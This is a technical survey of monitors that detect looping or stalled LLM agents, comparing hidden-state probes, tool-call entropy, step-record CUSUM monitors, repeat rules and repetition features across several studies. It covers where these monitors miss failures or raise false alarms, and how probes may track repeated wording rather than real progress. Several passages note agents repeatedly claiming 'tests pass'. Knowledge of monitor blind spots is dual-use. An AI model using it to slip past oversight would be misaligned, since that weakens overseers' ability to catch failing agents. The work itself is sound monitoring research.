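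This blind spot arises partly because a run counts as wandering only if the probe got it wrong, which gives any other signal tested on these 20 runs an advantage. The threshold may also contribute. If the AUROC compares all 59 failures with the 40 successes at the same point in the run, the probe must have scored the wandering runs below the successful ones in about 80% of pairs to reach 0.934, even if it ranked the other 39 failures perfectly. In that case, a threshold higher than 0.70 might have caught many of the wandering runs.

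### Tool-call entropy in an eight-call example

The wandering agents kept switching between the same few tools, for example running the tests, viewing a file and running the tests again. Tool-call entropy measures this narrowing of tool use with the same formula as next-token entropy, but uses each tool's share of recent calls instead of token probabilities.

Suppose an agent's last eight calls were search, view, view, edit, test, view, edit and test. Search makes up 1/8 of the calls, view 3/8, and edit and test 2/8 each. Their $-p \ln p$ terms are 0.260, 0.368, 0.347 and 0.347, which add up to an entropy of 1.32 nats. If the agent then alternates between test and view for eight calls, each makes up half of the calls and the entropy falls to $\ln 2$, or 0.69 nats.

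The calculation uses only the names of the tools, which leads to errors in both directions:

| Eight calls | Entropy | Is it an action loop? |
|---|---|---|
| search, view, view, edit, test, view, edit, test | 1.32 | no |
| test and view in turn, with the same results each time | 0.69 | yes |
| view, for eight different files | 0 | no |
| search, view, edit, test, then the same four calls again with the same results | 1.39 | yes |

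The agent in the third row has the lowest possible entropy even though every call returns new information, while the agent in the last row is looping with the highest entropy that four tools allow. A fall in tool-call entropy therefore shows only that an agent has settled on a few tools. A monitor needs the arguments and results of the calls to show that the agent is looping.

Agents doing ordinary work also narrow the range of tools they use. Aegis, in *Tool Distribution Drift in 1,960 Tau-Bench Agent Trajectories*, ran a detector of this kind on customer-service agents. Among runs with at least eight tool calls, 39.8% showed a fall in tool entropy of 0.3 nats or more. One repeated call can be enough to cause such a fall. Four calls to four different tools have an entropy of 1.39 nats, but if two of the four calls go to the same tool, the entropy is 1.04. A customer-service agent may also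 look up several things at the start and need only one or two tools at the end.

### Six detectors on the same runs

Vicentino tried six detectors on the 20 wandering and 40 successful runs. The counts below follow from the published percentages:

| Detector | What it reads | Wandering runs caught | Successful runs flagged |
|---|---|---|---|
| Text check after the run | text | 7 (35%) | 0 |
| Text check as an early warning | text | 6 (30%) | 6 (15%) |
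| Persistent claims of completion | text | 2 (10%) | 2 (5%) |
| Disagreement between layers | hidden states | 13 (65%) | 12 (30%) |
| Stable hidden states | hidden states | 3 (15%) | 2 (5%) |
| Fall in tool-call entropy | actions | 11 (55%) | 2 (5%) |

The third detector looked for phrases such as "tests pass" in consecutive turns, because Vicentino expected a wandering agent to keep declaring its work complete. But successful agents did this more persistently. Wandering agents varied their wording but kept using the same tools, so their repetition was easier to find in their actions than in their text.

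Combining the after-run text check with tool-call entropy caught 14 of the 20 wandering runs, still with two false alarms. But this detector works on finished runs, so it gives no lead time. For live use, caiovicentino, who posted the study on the LessWrong forum, recommends combining the text check with disagreement between layers. That combination caught 16 runs with a lead of 15 turns, but falsely flagged 30% of the successful runs. Hidden states therefore contributed to the early warning even in the study that seems to count against them.

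All these rates are rough. Catching 14 of 20 is consistent with a true rate from 46% to 88%, and flagging 2 of 40 with a true rate from about 1% to 17%. Small changes to the threshold also matter. When Vicentino lowered the entropy threshold from 0.45 to 0.40, the number of wandering runs caught fell from 10 to 5, with one false alarm at each threshold. The revised version of *Tool-Entropy Collapse* emphasizes the sample size of 20 and calls tool-call entropy a promising candidate, while the original called it a breakthrough.

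### Checks on Llama, GPT-5 and other tasks

Vicentino then looked for the same fall in public records of other coding agents. The last column divides the median tool-call entropy of wandering runs by that of successful runs:

| Model | Wandering runs | Successful runs | Ratio |
|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen3.6-27B | 20 | 40 | 0.41 |
| Llama 70B | 1,358 | 488 | 0.41 |
| GPT-5 | 137 | 664 | 0.71 |

The samples are large enough to rule out chance as the cause of the differences. The data support the fall in entropy but not the blind spot, because nobody outside OpenAI can run a probe on GPT-5's hidden states. The definition of success may also explain part of the gap. A successful coding run ends with a call to the finish tool, which a wandering run never makes. If an agent makes four test calls and four view calls, replacing one view call with a finish call raises the entropy from 0.69 to 0.97.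 That change alone would give a ratio of 0.71, provided the calculation includes the final call.

Two other checks gave no support. In records from Claude 3.7 Sonnet, successful and failed runs followed identical tool sequences. Vicentino attributes this to how the creators had selected the runs for training. The MALT dataset from METR, an organisation that evaluates AI models, covers more than 15 kinds of task and labels the runs in which an agent gives up. Tool-call entropy averaged 1.459 in those runs and 1.449 in successful ones. Giving up may not be the same as wandering, and these agents had few tools to choose from. In the extreme case, an agent that does everything through a single command-line tool has a tool-call entropy of zero whether or not it loops.

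### Where the decision to finish appears

A follow-up, *The Lever Is Late* (2026), helps explain why the probe was so confident. On the same 99 runs, a probe could detect an assessment that the task was done in the middle of the network, around layer 23. The decision to call the finish tool appeared only in layers 51 to 63, after the layer the original probe read. At the points where the agent could have finished, the model gave the finish call an average probability of 0.59 in successful runs and 0.07 in wandering ones.

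Experiments that changed the hidden states supported this account. Stimulating the internal feature for "done" left the probability of finishing almost unchanged. Copying late-layer states from a successful run on a matching task made the agent call the finish tool at 5 of 12 decision points in wandering runs, compared with none without the change. The sample is tiny, and a cruder version that used the average successful state worked at only 3 of 12 points, which could be chance. Still, the results suggest that the blind spot is limited to the layer and question tested. A monitor that reads the last layers, or the probability of the finish call, might do better.

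In *Modality Matters* (2026), sending a single new user message when tool-call entropy collapsed raised the share of the 20 wandering cases that finished from 30% to 70%. A message with no useful content worked as well as a request for a new plan. A message sent at a random moment might have worked as well. Since 30% finished without the message, wandering seems to depend partly on luck.

### Failure predicted from the first round

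Ruan, Huang and colleagues (2026), in *Doomed from the Start*, wanted to save computation by stopping agents that were going to fail. They used three small models in two text environments. In TextCraft, the agent has to make an item by following a series of recipes, and in WebShop, buy a product that matches a request. They ran each model 800 times in each environment, with a limit of 20 rounds per run in TextCraft and 10 in WebShop.

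Ruan and colleagues used a linear probe to predict whether a run would fail, based on the hidden state at the last token of the agent's action in each of the first six rounds. They kept all attempts at the same task together when splitting the data, so the probe could not score well by recognising a task from its training.

On TextCraft, the probe's AUROC in the first round was 0.86 for Qwen 2.5 7B and 0.81 for Qwen3 1.7B. On WebShop, the signal took longer to develop. For Qwen3 1.7B, the AUROC was 0.591 in the first round but rose to 0.896 by the third and above 0.92 later. For Llama 3.2 3B, it stayed near chance for the first two rounds. The claim that failure is predictable from the first round therefore holds for only some combinations of model and benchmark.

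For comparison, a second classifier used only five features of the agent's behaviour: the average log-probability of its action tokens in the current round, the same average for earlier rounds, the number of tokens generated, the length of the text so far, and the number of earlier rounds with error messages. It was barely better than chance in the first round and became useful only around the third or fourth. By then, over a third of the runs had ended. Adding these features to the probe did not improve it.

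To turn the probe into a stopping rule, the researchers set a separate threshold for each round. A run that would have succeeded has to survive all six checks, so the risks add up. If two checks each let through 98% of such runs, together they let through between 96% and 98%, depending on whether they stop the same ones. A search over combinations of thresholds found the one that saved most while keeping a chosen share of the successes:

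| Environment | Model | Tokens saved, keeping 90% of successes | Tokens saved, keeping 95% |
|---|---|---|---|
| TextCraft | Qwen 2.5 7B | 60.2% | 45.0% |
| TextCraft | Llama 3.2 3B | 34.7% | 17.2% |
| TextCraft | Qwen3 1.7B | 47.3% | 26.8% |
| WebShop | Qwen 2.5 7B | 35.9% | 20.6% |
| WebShop | Llama 3.2 3B | 24.7% | 13.6% |
| WebShop | Qwen3 1.7B | 54.9% | 41.5% |

These savings have a cost, because the 90% target sacrifices about one in ten of the runs that would have succeeded. At the 95% target, the behaviour features alone saved much less: 9.9% compared with the probe's 41.6% for Qwen3 1.7B on WebShop, and 24.8% compared with 42.2% for Qwen 2.5 7B on TextCraft. (The researchers computed the hidden states afterwards from saved runs and did not measure running time.)

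The first-round signal may largely reflect how difficult the task is. The same may be true of the probe that predicted whether code would be correct before the model had written any. A classifier that reads the task description would show how much of the result comes from difficulty, but Ruan and colleagues did not include one. They have eight attempts at every TextCraft task, so they could also test whether the probe separates good attempts from bad ones at the same task.

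### Predicting failure and detecting a loop are different problems

An agent in WebShop might misread the request and confidently buy the wrong item in four rounds, which is a failure without a loop. Another might open the same page three times and still buy the right item. A probe can't detect a loop in the first round, because the agent has had no chance to repeat anything. It can only detect conditions that make failure, and perhaps a later loop, more likely.

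Chen and colleagues found that looping and failure were only loosely connected. Their Qwen3-8B agent failed in 85% of runs with a loop and 68% of runs without one. A perfect loop detector would therefore miss many failures, and 15% of the runs it flagged would be successful. The gap was wider for Gemini 3.1 Pro, which failed in 48% of runs with a loop and 12% of runs without one.

The same researchers also trained agents to avoid loops. Their method, DeLoop, finds each repeated call in an agent's own runs and the first later action that broke the loop, then trains the model to prefer that action. In Qwen3-8B, the share of tasks with a loop fell from 57.3% to 6.1%, but task success rose only from 25.1% to 25.9%, so this smaller model seems to have failed mostly for other reasons. Success rose by about seven percentage points in models with 14 and 32 billion parameters, so loops may matter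 more when a model could otherwise solve the task.

### Why the two studies disagree

Timing explains part of the disagreement. Ruan and colleagues compared signals in the first six rounds, when an agent has taken few actions for a monitor to count. Vicentino's best tool-entropy detector classified finished runs, some of which had been looping for many turns.

Vicentino's follow-up *No Better Than Behavioral* (2026) compared the signals at a similar stage of the same 99 runs. Early in wandering runs, hidden states changed slightly less from turn to turn. One measure of this change predicted wandering with an AUROC of 0.695, compared with 0.688 for tool-call entropy over the first ten calls. The late entropy detector reached 0.888, so most of its advantage came from waiting until later in the run. The sample is too small to show that the two early signals are equal, since the 95% range for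 their difference runs from −0.17 to +0.21. The hidden-state measure was a simple rate of change, and a trained probe might have predicted wandering better.

The two studies also measured different behaviour. None of the five features in *Doomed from the Start* records which tools an agent used or whether it repeated a call. The result shows that hidden states beat those five features, but it is little evidence of how they would compare with a monitor designed to find repetition. Such a monitor would have no repetition to detect in the first round, but by the fourth or fifth it might close part of the gap with hidden states.

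The probes also had different targets. Ruan and colleagues trained theirs on whether the run would succeed. Vicentino's probe seems to have detected whether the work was done, which is not quite the same as whether the agent would submit it. In *Modality Matters*, the agent produced a correct fix in around 23% of the wandering cases without the interrupting message and around 50% with it. So the probe may sometimes have been right about the patch even though the run counted as a failure.

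Given these differences, the results do not contradict each other. A fair comparison would need a probe trained on labelled loops and a monitor that reads the tool calls and their results, both tested at the same turn of the same runs. Some hidden-state research is moving in that direction. *TACT* (Sui, Chen and colleagues, 2026) uses hidden states to look for coding agents that keep reasoning over information they already have, or call tools without gathering new evidence.

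### What step records achieve alone

In *Real-Time Detection and Repair of LLM Agent Failures*, Dubey (2026) built a monitor that uses a record of each step instead of hidden states. The record contains a numerical summary of the text, the uncertainty of its tokens, and details such as the tool used, the output length and any error. A small recurrent network learns from healthy runs to predict the next step's record. The monitor adds up the prediction errors with CUSUM, separately for the text, the uncertainty and the action details, and raises an alarm when any total exceeds what is normal in healthy runs. It takes less than a millisecond per step.

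According to the abstract of *Real-Time Detection and Repair of LLM Agent Failures* on Hugging Face, the monitor detected 71% of failures at a 5% false-alarm budget on 2,823 agent runs. The full paper shows, however, that the 71% figure and an AUROC of 0.872 come from simulated records. A program wrote those records without running a language model and built in the signs that the monitor was supposed to find. Dubey states that the paper bases no claim about real use on them.

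The 2,823 live runs gave much more varied results. Dubey deliberately caused most of the failures, and the share detected depended on the kind of failure and on the set of runs:

| Failure | Share detected in different sets of live runs |
|---|---|
| Loops | 48–100% |
| Series of tool errors | 17–100% |
| Drift away from the goal | 66–86% in four of five sets |
| Malformed tool results | 5–50% |
| Irrelevant documents | 0–20% |

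Loops were among the easiest failures to detect, as expected with a monitor that records actions. Dubey removed the token uncertainties in four sets of runs and the AUROC did not change, so the method also suits closed models whose token probabilities are unavailable.

The monitor's false-alarm rate could exceed its 5% budget. In one comparison, it caught 54% of failures but also flagged 11 of 63 healthy runs, or 17%. It also needed to be fitted to each agent. A monitor fitted to a Qwen agent had an AUROC of 0.527 on a Llama agent doing the same tasks, and flagged 75% of the healthy runs. Refitting it on the Llama agent's own healthy runs raised the AUROC to 0.885.

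It is unclear how well the loop results apply to loops that arise naturally. In Dubey's repair experiment, the agents looped because a tool kept returning the same broken result. Among 30 runs without deliberate interference, 11 failed, none by looping. The monitor ranked these failures no better than chance.

Simple rules also helped here. Checking that each tool result had a form the tool could return caught 44% of the loops and flagged none of 1,825 healthy runs. A hard limit stopped looping agents after 10 steps instead of 30 in all five trials. Going back and trying again did not help these agents because the tool was still broken.

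Dubey accepts that hidden states beat step records when a monitor can read them, citing early failure prediction like that in *Doomed from the Start*. But Dubey does not run a probe on the paper's own data, and Vicentino's results suggest that whether hidden states do better depends on the type of failure and the stage of the run.

### The exact rule in DeLoop

Chen and colleagues detect loops with a rule that needs no training. For each step $t$, it combines the tool call $a_t$, rewritten in a standard format by a function $\kappa$, with the result $o_t$:

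$$x_t = (\kappa(a_t),\, o_t)$$

The step is a looping action if the same pair occurred at any earlier step, and one such step is enough to label the whole run as looping. The repeats need not be consecutive, so the rule also detects an agent that cycles through several calls. OpenHands, a widely used coding agent, uses a stricter rule that applies only when the same action gives the same result four times in a row.

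Comparing results matters a great deal. In the Qwen3-8B agent, 29.9% of repeated calls returned something new, and a rule that compared only the calls would have flagged all of them. But requiring identical results makes the rule easy to evade by accident, and some of the repeats that it does flag are sensible:

| Earlier step | Later step | Verdict |
|---|---|---|
| run the tests → "2 failed in 0.31 s" | run the tests → "2 failed in 0.29 s" | not a loop |
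| search "cache eviction bug" → five documents | search "bug in cache eviction" → the same five | not a loop |
| open `cache.py` → its contents | open `cache.py` → the same contents, which the agent no longer has in its context | loop |

In the first invented case, the results differ only in running time and give the agent no new information. A monitor could remove the times before comparing results. The reworded search is harder to detect because the call changes while the documents returned stay the same. Comparing only the results would catch it, but would also treat every "file not found" as a repeat.

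The last case is common in long runs, where the system replaces older steps with a summary to save space. The Qwen3-8B agent looped in 29.0% of runs with the full history and in 57.3% with summaries. In a test on 300 histories, the agent repeated its latest call 3.3% of the time when the record of that call was kept and 48.8% of the time when the researchers had removed it. Reopening a file is reasonable for an agent that has lost the file's contents, so an alarm then points to a fault in how the system manages the agent's memory.

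Blocking repeated calls did not stop the agent from proposing them. When a program refused such calls and returned the earlier result, the agent proposed a call it had already made in 71.3% of tasks, compared with 69.8% without the block.

### Search loops in solved and failed tasks

An agent can also stop making progress without repeating itself exactly. In *What Resolve Rate Hides*, Shu, Chong and colleagues (2026) introduce TraceProbe, a program that translates the records of different coding agents into a common format and searches them for unproductive patterns. One such pattern, the "search loop", is at least 10 consecutive searches or file reads without an edit or test. They applied TraceProbe to 2,500 runs, in which five combinations of model and agent software each attempted the same 500 tasks from the benchmark SWE-bench Verified.

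Search loops occurred in 41.1% of the runs that solved the task and 56.1% of those that failed. The difference is real but too small to predict the outcome of a single run well. Of the about 1,130 runs with a search loop, roughly two-thirds succeeded. Predicting failure from the presence of a search loop gives an AUROC of only 0.575.

Task difficulty explains part of the difference. Search loops occurred in 34.2% of runs on easy tasks, 49.5% on medium ones and 67.6% on hard ones, and failures were concentrated on the harder tasks. If looping depended only on these three difficulty levels, the rates would be about 43% for solved tasks and 50% for failed ones, which accounts for roughly 6 of the 15 percentage points.

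An agent can meet this definition of a search loop without repeating anything, for example by reading ten different files to understand a large program. TraceProbe has a separate rule for an agent that makes the same search twice within ten actions, which is closer to an action loop. These repeated searches occurred in 9.6% of solved runs and 11.4% of failed runs. On SWE-bench Pro, a harder benchmark, repeated searches were slightly more common in successful runs, while search loops were still more common in failed ones.

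The agent's software also affects these patterns. On SWE-bench Pro, Claude Code and OpenCode used the same model, Claude Opus 4.6, and solved similar shares of the tasks. But the agent read the same file at least three times within ten actions, without editing it in between, in 16.9% of the runs with Claude Code and 43.6% of those with OpenCode. A threshold chosen for one could therefore raise far too many alarms on the other.

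## Whether hidden-state detectors read meaning or repeated wording

When a rule that compares tool calls raises an alarm, anyone can check which calls matched, but a probe gives only a score. That score might reflect a lack of progress or only repeated wording, which a program could find in the text without access to the model.

### What one hidden state contains

The last layer's hidden state $h$ determines the next-token probabilities. The model multiplies $h$ by a set of weights $w_i$ for each vocabulary item $i$ and converts the results into probabilities:

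$$p_i = \frac{e^{w_i \cdot h}}{\sum_j e^{w_j \cdot h}}$$

Anyone who has $h$ and these weights can calculate the entropy at that step exactly, so the entropy adds no information to $h$. But a monitor that averages entropy over hundreds of tokens uses hundreds of hidden states, and any one of them may lack information that the average contains.

A linear probe may also fail to extract the entropy. Suppose the vocabulary has two tokens and the hidden state $h$ is a single number, the logarithm of the ratio of their probabilities. The entropy is 0.69 nats when $h = 0$ and 0.09 nats when $h$ is either 4 or −4. A linear probe's score can only rise or only fall as $h$ increases, so no threshold puts 4 and −4 on one side and 0 on the other. Real hidden states have thousands of numbers, which gives a probe more ways to approximate the entropy, but it may still fail.

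Periodicity depends on a long stretch of text, and a single hidden state may not preserve that text in a usable form. Nikolaou, Mencattini and colleagues (2025), in *Language Models are Injective and Hence Invertible*, proved that different texts almost never produce the same hidden state at the last token. The proof assumes exact arithmetic, but the researchers also found no matching hidden states in billions of comparisons on six models. In principle, the last hidden state therefore identifies the whole text, including any cycle in it. Recovering the text is much harder. Their method needs the hidden state at every position, and they leave open how to recover the text efficiently from the last one alone.

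Badger (2026), in *Language Model Memory and Memory Models for Language*, trained a second network to reconstruct a text from its last hidden state. With a 1-billion-parameter Llama model, the network recovered 35% of the tokens in 16-token texts but only 5% in 512-token texts. Repetitive text should be easier to reconstruct, and a monitor only has to detect that the text is repeating. Still, a looping model can attend to earlier copies, so its current state doesn't have to store the length of the cycle.

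Even if a hidden state contains a fact, a probe may not find it. In *Monitoring the Internal Monologue*, Chrabaszcz, Szymczyk and colleagues used probes to predict the later behaviour of reasoning models. Probes that averaged the hidden states or read only the last token performed close to chance, while those that took the maximum over the tokens reached AUROCs of up to 0.95. A probe may also fail because of a fault in the experiment. In about half of the traces that Subhnil and colleagues studied, the hidden state stored for the final step came from an earlier step.

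With few labels, a probe can also rely on accidental patterns. Among 3,000 unrelated features, the one that best matches 35 labels would typically correlate with them at nearly 0.6 by chance.

### Features and layers linked to repetition

Researchers can use a sparse autoencoder to study what hidden states represent. This small network rewrites each hidden state as a sum of a few features chosen from thousands. In *Understanding the Repeat Curse in Large Language Models from a Feature Perspective*, Yao, Yang and colleagues (2025) used existing autoencoders for three models. They first found the layers that contributed most to repeating a word rather than continuing with a different one, and chose two in each model, both in roughly its last third.

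They then amplified the features in those layers one at a time, let the model answer questions, and scored the answers for repeated words. A feature counted as a repetition feature if the score reached 0.4. The table gives average scores on questions that ask for lists, after the researchers changed all the repetition features in one layer:

| Model and layer | Unchanged | Repetition features amplified | As many other features amplified | Repetition features suppressed |
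|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-2 small, layer 9 | 0.37 | 0.72 | 0.37 | 0.19 |
| Gemma 2 2B, layer 22 | 0.28 | 0.68 | 0.32 | 0.25 |
| Llama 3.1 8B, layer 29 | 0.25 | 0.66 | 0.27 | 0.18 |

Repetition rose when the features were amplified partly because the researchers had selected them for that effect. The fall in repetition when the features were suppressed is better evidence that they contribute to it. But a monitor needs features that become active whenever text repeats, and a feature that can cause repetition may not do that. Many of the features found on more than one set of questions concerned names, time or mathematics, so amplifying them may simply have kept the model on one subject.

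Other studies looked for parts of the model that respond to repetition. *Repetition Neurons* (2024) collected 1,000 repetitive texts from each of four models and compared the activity of individual neurons before and after repetition began, defined as the second appearance of a repeated 10-token sequence. Wang, Yang and colleagues (2026), in *Rewriting or Reweighting?*, found that 20 to 61 internal units were enough to identify repetition in each of 23 models, with 97–99% accuracy on new examples. Strengthening the signal in these units increased repetition in every model. Repeated wording is therefore easy to detect from a model's internal activity, and a probe could perform well by detecting only that.

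*Uncovering Uncontrolled Repetition Through Residual Stream Dynamics* (Zhang, Zhou and colleagues, 2026) traces the signal to much earlier layers. The researchers used inputs designed to provoke loops and kept only outputs in which one or two tokens repeated at least ten times. Each layer adds its output to a running total called the residual stream. The researchers compared each layer's additions at matching points in successive cycles and looked for the layer whose additions changed least. In three models, this was always one of layers 0 to 3 for loops and one of layers 9 to 18 for normal text.

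This is consistent with the findings about later layers, because Yao and colleagues looked for layers that push the model towards a repeat, while Zhang, Zhou and colleagues looked for layers whose output stays steady. Early layers mostly process the current token and simple local patterns, so their output should hardly change when a model writes the same token repeatedly.

To rule out this explanation, the researchers tested five outputs in which the model described an image and then repeated a word ten times, as instructed. The most stable layers were in the middle, as in normal text. But the repeated word makes up only about a third of each of the two published examples. The method aligns its comparisons with a cycle only if one repeated phrase covers more than half of the output. Otherwise it compares neighbouring tokens, so most of these comparisons would have involved the ordinary description.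 The control therefore provides little evidence about long stretches of legitimate repetition.

The early layers seem to help sustain loops. Weakening 5% of the numbers in the stream at the chosen layer cut the average loop rate of three image-reading models from 85.5% to 28.5%, and accuracy on ordinary questions barely changed. In another experiment, replacing the selected numbers with values from a normal run stopped 80% of the loops, compared with 40% when the numbers were chosen at random. But a simple rule that prevented the models from repeating a phrase lowered the loop rate to 4% or less.

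The same repeated text can also arise from different internal processes. Mahaut and Franzon (2025), in *Repetitions are not all alike*, compared loops that began after ordinary sentences with the same loops produced by putting the repeated passage in the prompt. The models were much less certain during the first few cycles when the passage was in the prompt, and some attention heads, the components that draw information from earlier tokens, contributed to only one kind of loop. Internal signals can therefore indicate how a repetition started, although certainty became similar as the loops continued.

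### What a probe may learn from verbatim loops

A probe learns whatever best separates its training examples, and two of the main detectors learned from repeated wording. *Circular Reasoning* trained its classifier on sentences from inside verbatim loops, and Xie and colleagues labelled their training chunks by similarity to earlier chunks.

A simplified example shows the effect. Suppose a hidden state contains two useful numbers. The first averages 3 when the wording repeats and −3 when it doesn't. The second averages 1 when the reasoning has stalled and −1 when it is progressing. Both vary independently with a standard deviation of 1. If the training set contains only verbatim loops and healthy text with varied wording, the best linear classifier gives the first number three times as much weight as the second:

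| Text | First number | Second number | Score | Verdict |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Verbatim loop | 3 | 1 | 10 | loop |
| Healthy text, varied wording | −3 | −1 | −10 | healthy |
| Table that makes progress | 3 | −1 | 8 | loop |
| Semantic loop | −3 | 1 | −8 | healthy |

The classifier is almost perfect on the first two kinds of text and wrong about the others. A threshold low enough to catch the semantic loop would also flag the table, which scores far higher. The second number alone would separate stalled from progressing text with an AUROC of 0.92, while the trained classifier's AUROC is only 0.67 when the wording is equally varied. The hidden state contains information about progress, but in the training examples a lack of progress always came with repeated wording.

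Some evidence suggests that wording is also the stronger signal in real models. *Polysemanticity or Polysemy?* (2026) compared internal activity for pairs of words in nine models ranging from 110 million to 70 billion parameters. The same word used in two senses produced more similar activity than two different words with the same meaning. In GPT-2, the word's form had less influence in later layers.

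*Differential syntactic and semantic encoding in LLMs* (2026) found that the hidden states of paraphrased sentences start out dissimilar, become more alike through the network, and diverge again at the last layer. Both *Circular Reasoning* and *Word Salad Chopper* use hidden states from the last layer, so semantic loops might be easier to detect from a middle layer.

Comparing hidden states by cosine similarity has further problems. *Computation Over Geometry* (2026) used sentence pairs matched for shared words and found that vectors computed separately for each sentence did not show whether the meanings matched. The model had to process both sentences together. A looping model has its earlier sentences in context, so a probe might find signs of a repeated idea that a comparison of separate vectors would miss. *Architecture-Dependent Causal Transfer of Activation States Across Large Language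 Models* (2026) found that averaging over all tokens gave similarities near 1.000 even for random pairs of words, because one early token dominated the average.

The hidden-state alarm in *Circular Reasoning* often goes off more than a thousand tokens before verbatim repetition begins, which is the best argument that it detects more than repeated wording. An alarm that early can't be a response to an exact copy of a sentence, but it could be a response to near-copies, shared phrases, or the words "But" and "Wait", which become more common before onset. *Circular Reasoning* describes the sentences in this period as "lexically distinct", but distinct sentences can still share such words.

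### A test with four kinds of text

A better test would vary wording and progress separately. In these invented examples, a model has to check that every box in a shipment is under a weight limit of 20 kg:

| | Progress | No progress |
|---|---|---|
| **Repeated wording** | Box 1 is 12 kg, so it passes. Box 2 is 9 kg, so it passes. Box 3 is 15 kg, so it passes. | Box 1 is 12 kg, so it passes. |
| **Varied wording** | Box 1 is 12 kg, so it passes. The second, at 9 kg, is fine too. Nor is there a problem with the third, which weighs 15. | Box 1 is 12 kg, so it passes. Nothing wrong with the first one, then. Its weight is well within the limit. |

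In longer versions of these texts, the detectors should respond roughly as follows:

| Text | Periodicity | Entropy | Similarity to earlier hidden states | Probe that reads wording | Probe that reads progress |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Repeated, no progress | alarm | near zero | very high | alarm | alarm |
| Repeated, progress | alarm | low, with possible rises at new numbers | high | alarm | no alarm |
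| Varied, no progress | no alarm | often normal | uncertain, depends on the layer | no alarm | alarm |
| Varied, progress | no alarm | normal | moderate, because the topic is the same | no alarm | no alarm |

The two probes give the same results on the first and last rows, so a test on verbatim loops and ordinary text can't distinguish them, but a test on the middle rows can. If the task were to rank varied text without progress above repeated text with progress, a probe that detected only progress would have an AUROC near 1, and one that detected only repeated wording would have one near 0. If the texts being compared were equally repetitive, the wording probe would score about 0.5.

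The labels must not depend on the wording, so in the shipment task, a program could record which boxes the model has checked. The four kinds of text should also have similar lengths and come from the same tasks, so that a probe can't succeed by recognising a long response or a hard problem. Text classifiers should get the same training examples as the probe.

*Structured but Silent* (2026) used hidden-state probes to predict which capabilities a user's request calls for, then tested them on 220 requests with misleading wording. A probe on Llama 3.1 8B was fully correct on 60% of them, compared with 36–39% for three text classifiers, one of which used sentence embeddings. On ordinary requests, the probe scored 94% and the text classifiers 83–86%. Hidden states clearly helped, but the probe's 34-point drop suggests that it relied partly on wording.

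Another useful check is to leave one style of wording out of the training set. *The Truth Was Never Gone* (2026) did this with five phrasings of an instruction. Its probes worked across phrasings at layers 24 and 32, but at earlier layers they depended on the wording. A loop detector could be tested the same way, with paraphrased loops kept for the final test.

*When Reasoning Goes Astray* (Zhang, Wang and colleagues, 2026) comes closest to the four-way test, though it uses attention instead of hidden states. Its system, RADAR, classifies reasoning as direct answering, useful reflection, excessive reflection or verbatim looping. Excessive reflection means returning to similar issues with little new information, much like a semantic loop. RADAR uses the trend in attention to the prompt, a comparison of how attention is spread over words in the prompt and the output, and the length of the output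 so far. Its accuracy averaged 89.8% across five models.

RADAR's categories came from different sources. Direct answers came mostly from easier questions, useful reflection from harder ones, and the two kinds of failure from inputs chosen to cause them. RADAR may therefore have partly detected where an example came from or how long the output was. It also has no category for outputs that repeat wording while still making progress, and its main results don't compare it with a detector based on text or entropy.

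### Access, running cost and retraining

The table compares what each kind of monitor requires, using hidden states of 3,584 numbers, the size in a 7-billion-parameter Qwen model:

| Signal | Access | Computation for each check | Work for a new model |
|---|---|---|---|
| Periodicity | text | a few thousand token comparisons for short cycles | check false alarms |
| Entropy | token probabilities | very little, because decoding already uses the probabilities | set a new threshold |
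| Hidden-state similarity | hidden states | 3,584 multiplications per saved state | choose a layer and threshold |
| Linear probe | hidden states | 3,584 multiplications | collect labels, choose a layer, train and set a threshold |
| RADAR | attention weights | a pass over the attention given to all earlier tokens | collect labels and train |

All these computations are small compared with the roughly 7 billion multiplications that such a model performs for one token. Even if a similarity monitor saved a state every 50 tokens, its last check in a 30,000-token response would take only about 2 million multiplications. Access to the hidden states is a bigger obstacle, because ordinary serving software returns text and the host has to modify it to read them. Attention weights are harder to obtain because many fast implementations never store them.

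RADAR saves computation by checking only when the combined length of the prompt and output reaches a power of two. It runs at most 16 checks in the first 32,768 tokens, but it would not examine a loop that began at token 9,000 until token 16,384.

A different model needs a new probe, but an updated version of the same model may need less work. Wang, Yang and colleagues tracked the internal directions associated with repetition while they trained Llama 3.1 8B to repeat itself either more or less often. Supervised fine-tuning, which trains a model to imitate example responses, turned these directions by 26–28° on average. Direct preference optimization, which trains a model to favour one response over another, turned them by only 4–7°.

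After fine-tuning, the original directions separated repetitive from normal text about 94% as well as the new ones, and after preference optimization they did so equally well. When the researchers applied both methods in sequence, the original directions did 90% as well in one experiment and 71% in the other. These figures assume that the boundary between repetitive and normal text can be redrawn within the old directions. A probe with fixed weights and a fixed threshold could lose more accuracy, so its operator would need new labelled runs after an update, at least to check that the probe still works.
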